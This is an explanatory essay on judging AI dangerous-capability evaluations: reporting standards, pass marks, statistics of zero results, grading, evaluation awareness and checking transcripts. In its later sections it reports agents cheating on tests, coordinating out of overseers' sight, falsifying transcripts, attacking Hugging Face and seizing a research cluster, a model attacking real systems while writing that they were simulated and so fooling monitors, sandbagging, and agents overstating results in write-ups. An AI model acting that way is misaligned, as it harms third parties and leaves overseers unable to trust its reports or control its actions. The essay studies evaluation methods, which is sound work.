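In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against the standard, which they had all helped to write. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best score for any benchmark was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report on Claude 4 and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were seven criteria that no report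 met. None of the reports included a sample question from its benchmarks, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the results that would have overturned its conclusion.

Reed and colleagues sent their scores to the companies for comment before finalising them, and they concede that reasonable people could score some items differently. They called for the same exercise on newer models, but nobody appears to have published one for the 2026 system cards.

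### The pass mark

A developer that chooses its pass mark after seeing the results can always put it just above the score. STREAM therefore asks developers to report which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice test on fixing problems in laboratory work, on which novices with a science degree score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score leads only to more testing, because the model might still lack that skill.

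Developers had done part of this by 2025. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI had internal thresholds. But Reed and colleagues could not find a statement of which combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. They accept that a developer may prefer to judge the evidence as a whole, which is hard to specify in advance, and suggest publishing a non-binding set of indicative results.

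The gap remained in November 2026. In one exercise reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of scientists worked on a problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, though no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model was below its second biology threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, agrees with the decision but objects that outsiders cannot tell what higher number would have changed it.

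### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is claimed to measure. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist who works on AI and biology, notes that naming the capital of Laos from memory is harder than picking it from a list of four cities. Both tasks test knowledge of geography, but they provide different evidence of it. Batalis applies the same point to safety tests. A model's success at finding errors that testers planted in published laboratory protocols does not establish that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment.

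Some gap between the test and the real task is unavoidable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that testers cannot watch an amateur build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. A developer that uses such a substitute has to argue that the result tells us about the real task. If the model did badly, the developer must show that the substitute is easier than the real task or a necessary part of it. If the model did well, the substitute may have left out something that makes the real task harder. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research group Epoch AI, makes this point about physical obstacles, such as practical laboratory work, which the existing tests arguably fail to measure. Epoch AI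 concluded that those tests were not strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests did make the danger plausible.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) is mainly about tests of whether a model responds well when harm is possible, but its warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" also applies to capability tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that small design choices, including the order of the answer options, can change results. Anthropic wants developers to start by defining what they want to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty.

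Anthropic gives refusal rate as an example of poor construct validity, because a model that refuses every conversation about suicide scores perfectly but fails the person who needs help. Refusals cause a different problem in capability tests. If a refusal is scored as a failed attempt, a capable model that refuses gets the same score as an incapable one, and the test misses a capability that anyone who gets around the refusals can use.

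### Elicitation

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can never establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because no method can show that the testers got the best possible performance out of it.

A model's own opinion that a step is impossible doesn't prove that the model can't do it, either. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) followed AI agents through 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. In some runs, an agent wrote in its progress summary that a step was impossible. The agents achieved such steps less often than in other runs, so the judgement was somewhat informative. But one model later achieved what it had called impossible in 43 cases and another in 18, or between 10% and 14% of the time.

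If the 2024 argument is right, a developer cannot prove that a model lacks an ability under every conceivable method. It can still defend a narrower claim that specifies the budget and the tools, like the one about the invented model M. A reviewer then has to judge whether the testers tried as hard as a capable attacker with those resources would. To do so, the reviewer can look at how the score changed as the budget grew. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the budget limited it more than the model's ability did.

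Safety precautions can make elicitation less thorough. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many of the tests that give models internet access. That was prudent, but a test without internet access is weaker evidence about an attacker who has it, and the report should mention the difference. Publishing every detail of the elicitation could also help attackers, so Reed and colleagues suggest that an independent body see the full account and publicly confirm that the work followed good practice.

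### Baselines

The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the model was clearly better than its predecessors, but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, which gives a very different impression from a modest improvement on the last version.

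They disclose a weakness in their comparison, which is that the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did, with several correct answers to find instead of one. A proper baseline comes from people who took the same test under comparable conditions. STREAM also calls for an account of how the testers recruited and motivated these people. Tired or badly paid experts will score low and make a model look more dangerous than it is, while a panel of the world's leading specialists can make a dangerous model look harmless.

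### How many clean trials show that an ability is absent

The 59 straight failures that the claim about model M required are one case of a general rule. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

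For 0 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 2.95%. A model with a true success rate of 2.95% would fail all 100 attempts only about one time in twenty, and a model with a higher rate would do so less often. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates the bound. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the statistics of zero results in 1983.

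A developer planning a test needs the formula the other way round. To show that the rate is below some limit p0, it needs at least

> n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p0)

attempts without a success, rounded up.

| To show a success rate below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of failure-free items needed to put an upper limit on a failure rate rises about tenfold each time the limit falls tenfold. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with long conversations and 1,000 for simple ones. If no items fail, the one-sided 95% upper bounds on the failure rate are 2.95% and 0.30%. Tests of these sizes can detect common problems, but they can't show that a rare one is absent.

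One success in 100 trials raises the bound to about 4.7%, and showing a rate below 0.1% with one success takes about 4,740 trials. Acceptable models can also easily fail a test of the minimum size. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a success. A developer who expects a rate close to the limit should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many successes to allow.

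In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a formal hypothesis test to decide whether a capability is absent. The test assumes that the model's success rate is at or above the limit, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. They applied the method to published data and found several widely cited evaluations too small to support the negative claims their authors made.

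They also offer a sequential test. After each trial, the tester compares how probable the results so far would be at an unacceptable success rate and at an acceptable one, and stops when the ratio crosses a threshold set in advance. When the ability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantee. A developer that stops whenever the results look good, or restarts the count after a success, cannot use either formula.

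Bukkapatnam and Karuturi add a correction for testing several abilities at once. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten unrelated abilities, it has about a 40% chance of wrongly passing at least one test. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error by ten. Each ability then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299 to show a rate below 1%.

### Why 300 runs may not be 300 trials

The formulas assume that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task often aren't. Suppose a model attempts ten hacking tasks 30 times each and never succeeds. Counting these attempts as 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1% on its success rate. But if the model lacks the one idea that a task requires, it will probably fail that task 30 times for the same reason, and the last 29 failures add little evidence. Counting each task only once gives ten trials and an upper bound of 26%.

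The effective number of trials usually lies between the number of tasks and the number of runs. Statisticians estimate it as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ρ at 0.3, the 300 runs count as about 31 independent trials, and the bound is about 9%. When every run fails, the data contain no information about ρ. Unless the developer can estimate it from other models that sometimes succeed, the cautious choice is to count each task as one trial.

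The number of independent trials also depends on the claim. Sixty fresh attempts on one simulated network can count as 60 trials for a claim about that network, but they count as only one for a claim about networks in general.

Published zeros are hard to compare for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) collected claims of zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's result was for repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge. A reader who put all three into the formula as plain trials would get three bounds that mean different things. A bare "0%" is worse, since it might be rounded and gives no n for the formula.

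### What the bound leaves out

The bound on the success rate accounts only for sampling error. It would be just as tight if the tasks were unrelated to real attacks or the prompts were carelessly written. It also describes a single attempt, while an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether 0.1% is low enough therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and whether anyone would notice the failures.

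Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, should change a reviewer's mind. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as probable if the model's rate of harmful responses is 0.5% than if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would be less than twice as probable if the rate were halved. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building ever larger benchmarks for such harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

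Kaur's figures measure how often a model does something under one testing procedure. Kaur agrees that a clean result is almost no evidence about whether any procedure could get the model to do it. Making the claim this specific removes much of the apparent disagreement with the 2024 paper, which holds that failing to elicit an ability is not strong evidence of its absence.

By the same arithmetic, elicitation can matter more than the number of trials. Kaur imagines a team of testers who would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. One failure by that team shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 prompts do in the 0.1% example. If the team were equally likely to succeed against both, its failure would not shift the odds. These rates are illustrative, and no developer can look up the real ones for a new model, but a reviewer can ask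 for evidence that the testers' methods work on models known to have the ability.

### Grading and uncertainty

When a test records no successes, the grader may have missed some. If the grader recognises only half of all real successes, the upper bound on the success rate after 0 successes in 100 attempts is 5.9% instead of 2.95%. For human graders, STREAM asks for their qualifications, how often they agreed, and whether they knew if an answer came from a person or a model. For an AI grader, it asks which model was used, what instructions it had, and how well its grades matched those of experts or another grader. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders can recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing tests suggests using a different model as the grader and reading some transcripts by hand.

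Graders can also give too much credit. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web-research test, in the model's system card after an improved check flagged 11 answers reached in ways the test's designers did not intend. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems. The model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. That change was tiny, but three answers could easily change the result of a capability test with only ten tasks.

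A report should state the margin of error and the number of runs for any result other than zero. AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some form of the same virology benchmark, but Reed and colleagues found labelled margins of error only in Google DeepMind's report.

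Margins of error are usually too narrow because they account for chance but not for the test's setup. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changing only the test environment's computing resources can shift a score by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. A developer that reports a two-point difference between its new model and its last one should be able to show that it tested both on the same setup.

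### Records and reruns

An outsider needs records that include the transcripts, the grades, the exact model version, the prompts and tools, the machine settings, and a list of every run the testers started. The published count for GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range handled a missing run correctly by mentioning the unfinished twelfth run and the reason, so a reader can decide whether the explanation is believable. Reviewers need to check the transcripts before relying on them, which they can't do if the developer has kept only the averages.

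Rerunning an evaluation with the same tasks and settings catches mistakes in running and counting, while changing the settings can show that a correct number was misleading. OpenAI's report on o3 used a virology test in which the model picks one right answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models in the format it recommends, which requires finding all the right answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably stopped reflecting differences between good models.

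Even a detailed report may not allow a full rerun, because the developer may have used a private version of the model, private tools or a private test. Outside evaluators also keep some material private. Under SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, developers may not train on SecureBio's tests. SecureBio withholds the answers to most private tasks and gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions. As a result, the developer can't check SecureBio's grading, and a third party would have to do it.

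### When a model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that the model was trying, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or do worse than it could. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts in its August 2026 risk report that models might lower their performance on dangerous-capability tests, either on a person's instructions or by their own choice.

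The possibility that a model is holding back weakens low scores much more than high ones, because a model can deliberately fail a test it could have passed but can't fake a success on a well-guarded one. More trials don't help, because the same cause would affect all of them. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a dangerous model would have a 10% chance of holding back throughout the test. Then it has at least a 10% chance of producing a clean result, with no successes, however long the test is, so no number of clean trials can favour "safe" over "dangerous" by more than ten to one. Zero successes in 2,995 trials would still give an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate, but that bound would apply to what the model chose to do rather than what it could do.

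Nobody has a good measure of how large the effect of evaluation awareness is. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Because the audits examine a model's conduct, we also cannot assume that the figure applies to tests of ability.

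OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This is surprising because the models often reason about how they are being evaluated, so one would expect them to behave better in tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

A low score therefore shows only that the model did not do the task, and a reviewer should ask what evidence the developer has that the model was trying. In the August report, Anthropic lists two related doubts among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models: its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and they might recognise tests more often than it believes.

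## Checking logs and transcripts before using them

Transcripts can help a reviewer judge whether a model was trying and whether it succeeded in the way the test's designers intended. But transcripts need to be verified before they can be treated as findings, and that includes checking the reliability of whoever read them.

METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an estimate can depend on how evaluators score runs in which the model cheated. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated in some runs, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours,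 with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

All three figures came from the same runs, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a developer's own scores and an extrapolation are weaker support than the test METR set out to run.

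### The checks, in order

The order of the checks matters because a later check is of little use if an earlier one fails. For example, even a very accurate reader can't find an incident in a transcript it never received.

1. **Is the set complete?** Besides counting the runs, find out what rule put a run in the set.
2. **Is it authentic?** Besides the people who handled the files, the model under test may be a suspect.
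3. **Does an independent record agree?** Network traffic, security alerts and the server logs of an affected company all exist outside the transcript.
4. **Did people read a sample by hand?** The sample should be random, and it should include runs that the automated reader passed as clean.
5. **How often does the automated reader err?** A reviewer needs both the share of real cases it catches and the share of clean transcripts it correctly passes.

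Developers often skip the third check, although outside records have been the first sign of trouble in serious cases. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on July 28, 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The institute discovered only then that agents in a routine cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations.

### The transcripts Anthropic did not scan

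Anthropic found its three incidents of July 2026 by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it had an AI agent do the search, which missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling files for METR. When they scanned this set, they discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems.

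Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The mistake in the July scan was in how Anthropic chose the 141,000 transcripts, which may have been analyzed perfectly. Anthropic picked runs according to its own beliefs about which tests could reach the internet, and the incidents happened because a misconfiguration had made some of those beliefs false. The wider search looked for traces of internet access in the transcripts themselves. That is a much better rule, and the change of rule matters more than the increase from thousands of transcripts to millions.

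The second search has limits too. It found four incidents out of four, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four about one time in twenty. The phrase "similar or worse severity" does not rule out milder cases, and a first pass that looks for internet access will not flag misconduct inside a sealed environment.

The Office of Rep. Casar asked in a letter whether there had been only three incidents, a question the fourth incident settled. The office also complained that Anthropic had not released the logs. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. Until METR reports, the count of four is based only on Anthropic's interpretation of its own records.

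### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

Complete logs don't help if the runs themselves were faulty. The Science of Evaluation team at UK AISI checked its own runs for faults. Nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025, each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. In each exercise the model had to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

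Those numbers would normally go into a report. The team then read some failed attempts at ten exercises by hand, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and searched for refusals and other signs of trouble, partly with keywords and partly with another AI model.

The worst fault was in the transcripts of a model the team calls B4. About 30% of them were roughly 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of B4's messages were some version of an apology for not being able to comply. B4 typically entered the apology in the tool for submitting flags, and it used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. It did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so at most about 500 were real tries. AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether B4 could solve exercises it had never attempted.

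There were also less dramatic faults. Three models tended to give up partway, saying the task was impossible or asking for more information, although no user was there to reply. Three models from one developer issued a command in fewer than 75% of their messages, but the software around them expected one in nearly every message. The two reasoning models from the other developer barely used their reasoning mode, even though the testers had set it to high. It is unclear how many more exercises the models would have solved without these problems, because the team did not fix them and rerun the tests.

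A simple count of messages was enough to reveal the problem with B4. The AI scanner, GPT-4.1, was less dependable. It worked better on single messages than on whole transcripts, it did not cover the models' hidden reasoning, and the team only spot-checked its answers. It flagged a negligible number of messages in the runs of B5, the newest model from one developer, but a keyword search found a refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. These results don't strictly conflict, since the scanner covered a subset of the runs and counted messages, not transcripts. Still, a reviewer who had only the scanner's result would have thought B5's runs were clean.

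The team recommends that testers look for positive evidence that a test measured what they intended, check it by more than one method, and publish the results of those checks next to the scores. Publishing them would cost a developer very little. AISI paid about £30 to run one question over 90 long transcripts.

### Correcting for the reader's mistakes

Suppose an AI reader flags 5% of a developer's transcripts for cheating. On transcripts that people have already labelled, it catches 80% of the real cheating (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of the honest runs (its specificity). The corrected rate is

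> true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
>
> = (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.78 ≈ 3.8%

Of 10,000 transcripts, about 385 would contain cheating. The reader would catch 308 of these and miss 77. It would also flag 192 of the 9,615 honest runs, so nearly two in five of its flags would be false alarms.

When cheating is this rare, the estimated rate depends heavily on specificity. If the reader correctly passed 96% of honest runs instead of 98%, the true rate would be 1.3%, and at 95% every flag could be a false alarm. A small labelled sample can't distinguish these cases. Two false alarms among 100 honest runs are compatible with a specificity anywhere from 93% to 99.8%, which puts the true rate between zero and about 6%. Twenty false alarms among 1,000 honest runs narrow the range to roughly 2.5% to 4.8%, assuming the 80% sensitivity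 is exact.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an AI monitor to look for cheating in cyber tests and found attempts by every model it analysed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it against cases people had found by hand. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

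That is right only if misses outnumber false alarms. In the example above, false alarms outnumber misses, so the flagged rate of 5% is higher than the true rate. With the same error rates, flags overstate the problem when the true rate is below about 9% and understate it above that. Correcting GPT-5.4's flagged rate of 14.1% would raise it to 15.5%. But these error rates are invented, and AISI's post does not give the real ones, so readers can't make the correction.

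Sensitivity is also hard to measure fairly. People find the obvious cases first, and a reader that catches 80% of those may catch far fewer of the subtle ones. Tuning a reader on a known incident also inflates its measured sensitivity. OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident. That was sensible, but the monitor's success on that incident is now weak evidence that it would catch the next one.

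The formula also assumes that the reader makes the same share of mistakes on the real set as on the labelled one. That assumption can fail if the model's reasoning persuades the reader. Anthropic tested new monitors on its July incidents and found that the monitors would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true.

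Using a model to read transcripts from related models adds another bias, because AI judges tend to prefer their own output. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models. 44% of the findings had largely disappeared, but this self-preference had grown stronger. An error rate measured on last year's reader is therefore poor evidence about this year's, and developers should measure the rate again whenever they change the reader or the model being read.

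### A model's account of its own work

A transcript contains a model's actions and what the model wrote about them. What it wrote is much weaker evidence, and Anthropic had to withdraw a claim that relied on such statements. In July the company said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had regularly written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated.

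Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown single outputs from the incident without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to think they came from a real system. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. The log showed only that the model wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

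Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated doesn't work well. In AISI's study of cheating, models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often did not mention the cheating, so someone who searched only the reasoning would have missed those cases.

Models' written reports have the same problem. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The agents' best effort achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups overstated these results, so a reviewer who had only the write-ups would have thought the models more capable than they were. In a report on safety work, the same overstatement would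 make the safeguards look better than they are.

A larger study at Carnegie Mellon University points the same way, though this account of it is second-hand, from Inc. Russia. Nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. About 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work that the system had not done. Some contained figures that contradicted the system's own logs. The checker was itself an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, and human scientists agreed with it on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Astra was also one of the nine systems being tested, and it wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed. Its first place may be deserved, but someone other than Astra should check the result, given what Queen and Zou found.

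Reading the logs by hand is slow. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that a team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs behind two agent-written papers. The effort was worthwhile because the logs showed that both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and stopped with over half of their API budget unspent. For most purposes, a reviewer can treat a model's summary like a third party's claim, as a reason to check the records.

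### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident needed all five checks at once, and there was too much material for anyone to read in full. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to fool the scoring system. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

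OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on August 26. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information.

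The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI defined the period under review as June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the transcripts they read date from July 7 onward. Their seven questions covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went. The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had locked it away.

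Some of the earlier evidence was gone because OpenAI had replaced the affected system on July 6, which erased the messages agents had left there. For June 26 to July 6, the investigators saw a single transcript, and OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search favored agents that took part in the attack, so the set couldn't show what share of agents joined. The investigators raised the problem, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. After removing the overlap between the two sets, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

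To test the new set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they held a little over 90% of the activity. This is a good check that other developers could copy, but it works only for agents that posted on the main board. The agents also used other channels, which the investigators believe carried a small minority of the traffic.

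Until the last visit, the team thought one recurring word was the name of a project phase. The extra data showed that it was the name of an agent that directed much of the work. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days.

One check is whether the transcripts are authentic. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts, so they researched ways to falsify them. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls whose record did not match what had happened. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary with the same title as the full report, puts the number at more than 96. Every case the team found was a small, easily spotted experiment inside an otherwise ordinary log, so it would be wrong to say that 7% of the transcripts were fakes.

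Better forgeries could have gone unnoticed. Wijk and colleagues accept this, but argue that tampering that erases its own traces is far more advanced than the crude tests they saw. If agents had progressed that far, some intermediate attempts should have been visible. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on whoever reads the transcripts being able to recognise an intermediate attempt.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team checked samples by hand where they could, but short extracts were hard to interpret without a lot of context, so the investigators often had to defer to the AI.

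They found several errors in Sol's analysis. While preparing one chart, Sol overlooked a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. It also reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. An agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents had approved it. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous".

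Sol also had a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Mother Jones reports that he had no strong reason to think the AI helpers would sabotage this investigation, but that he expects this to change in future ones. The team defends using AI helpers by saying that doing the work by hand would have been completely infeasible in the time available. That is surely true of the six days they had, but it is also a reason to allow more time.

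**What they could not rule out.** The report is unusually plain about this. The investigators could not exclude any of the following:

- Agents edited or deleted messages on the board. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days.
- Agents succeeded at some point in altering transcripts after the fact.
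- Sol lied in its analysis. They noticed no instance, but were not confident that they would have.
- Other models accounted for a small part of the activity.

They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, since every attempt they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. Under the rules for an unverified log, the report is strong evidence that agents coordinated, attacked Hugging Face and falsified some records, because a single instance is enough to establish each claim. It is much weaker evidence that no agent successfully concealed its actions.

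#### OpenAI's account, and the objections

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day, covers a longer period and dates the first unauthorised message to May 12. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not realise what it meant. After the attack on Hugging Face, from July 13 to 19, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on July 19 started the investigation that exposed them. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and says it did not affect customer data.

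OpenAI blames cheating that training had reinforced, agents that would not give up on hopeless tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. As evidence that agents would not give up, it reports that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The effort was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

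The published accounts share sources, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation for its own report, and the investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Hugging Face did its own forensic analysis and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. That record is the closest to an independent one because it comes from the victim, although OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report as well (Fortune, 2026). The accounts also differ in places. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI reports 14, and both quote the same line of the agent's reasoning. They may have counted at different moments, but a reviewer who needs the number should ask them.

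Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the three investigators, made the sharpest criticism of the investigation's scope. He told The Indian Express that the outside team had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part, because the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure probably matters more for judging the incident's severity. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outside assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, objected that no law required any oversight of such agents. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication, that the collaboration set an important precedent, and that it would use what it had learned to support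 future investigations better. The investigators praised the company for sharing so much.

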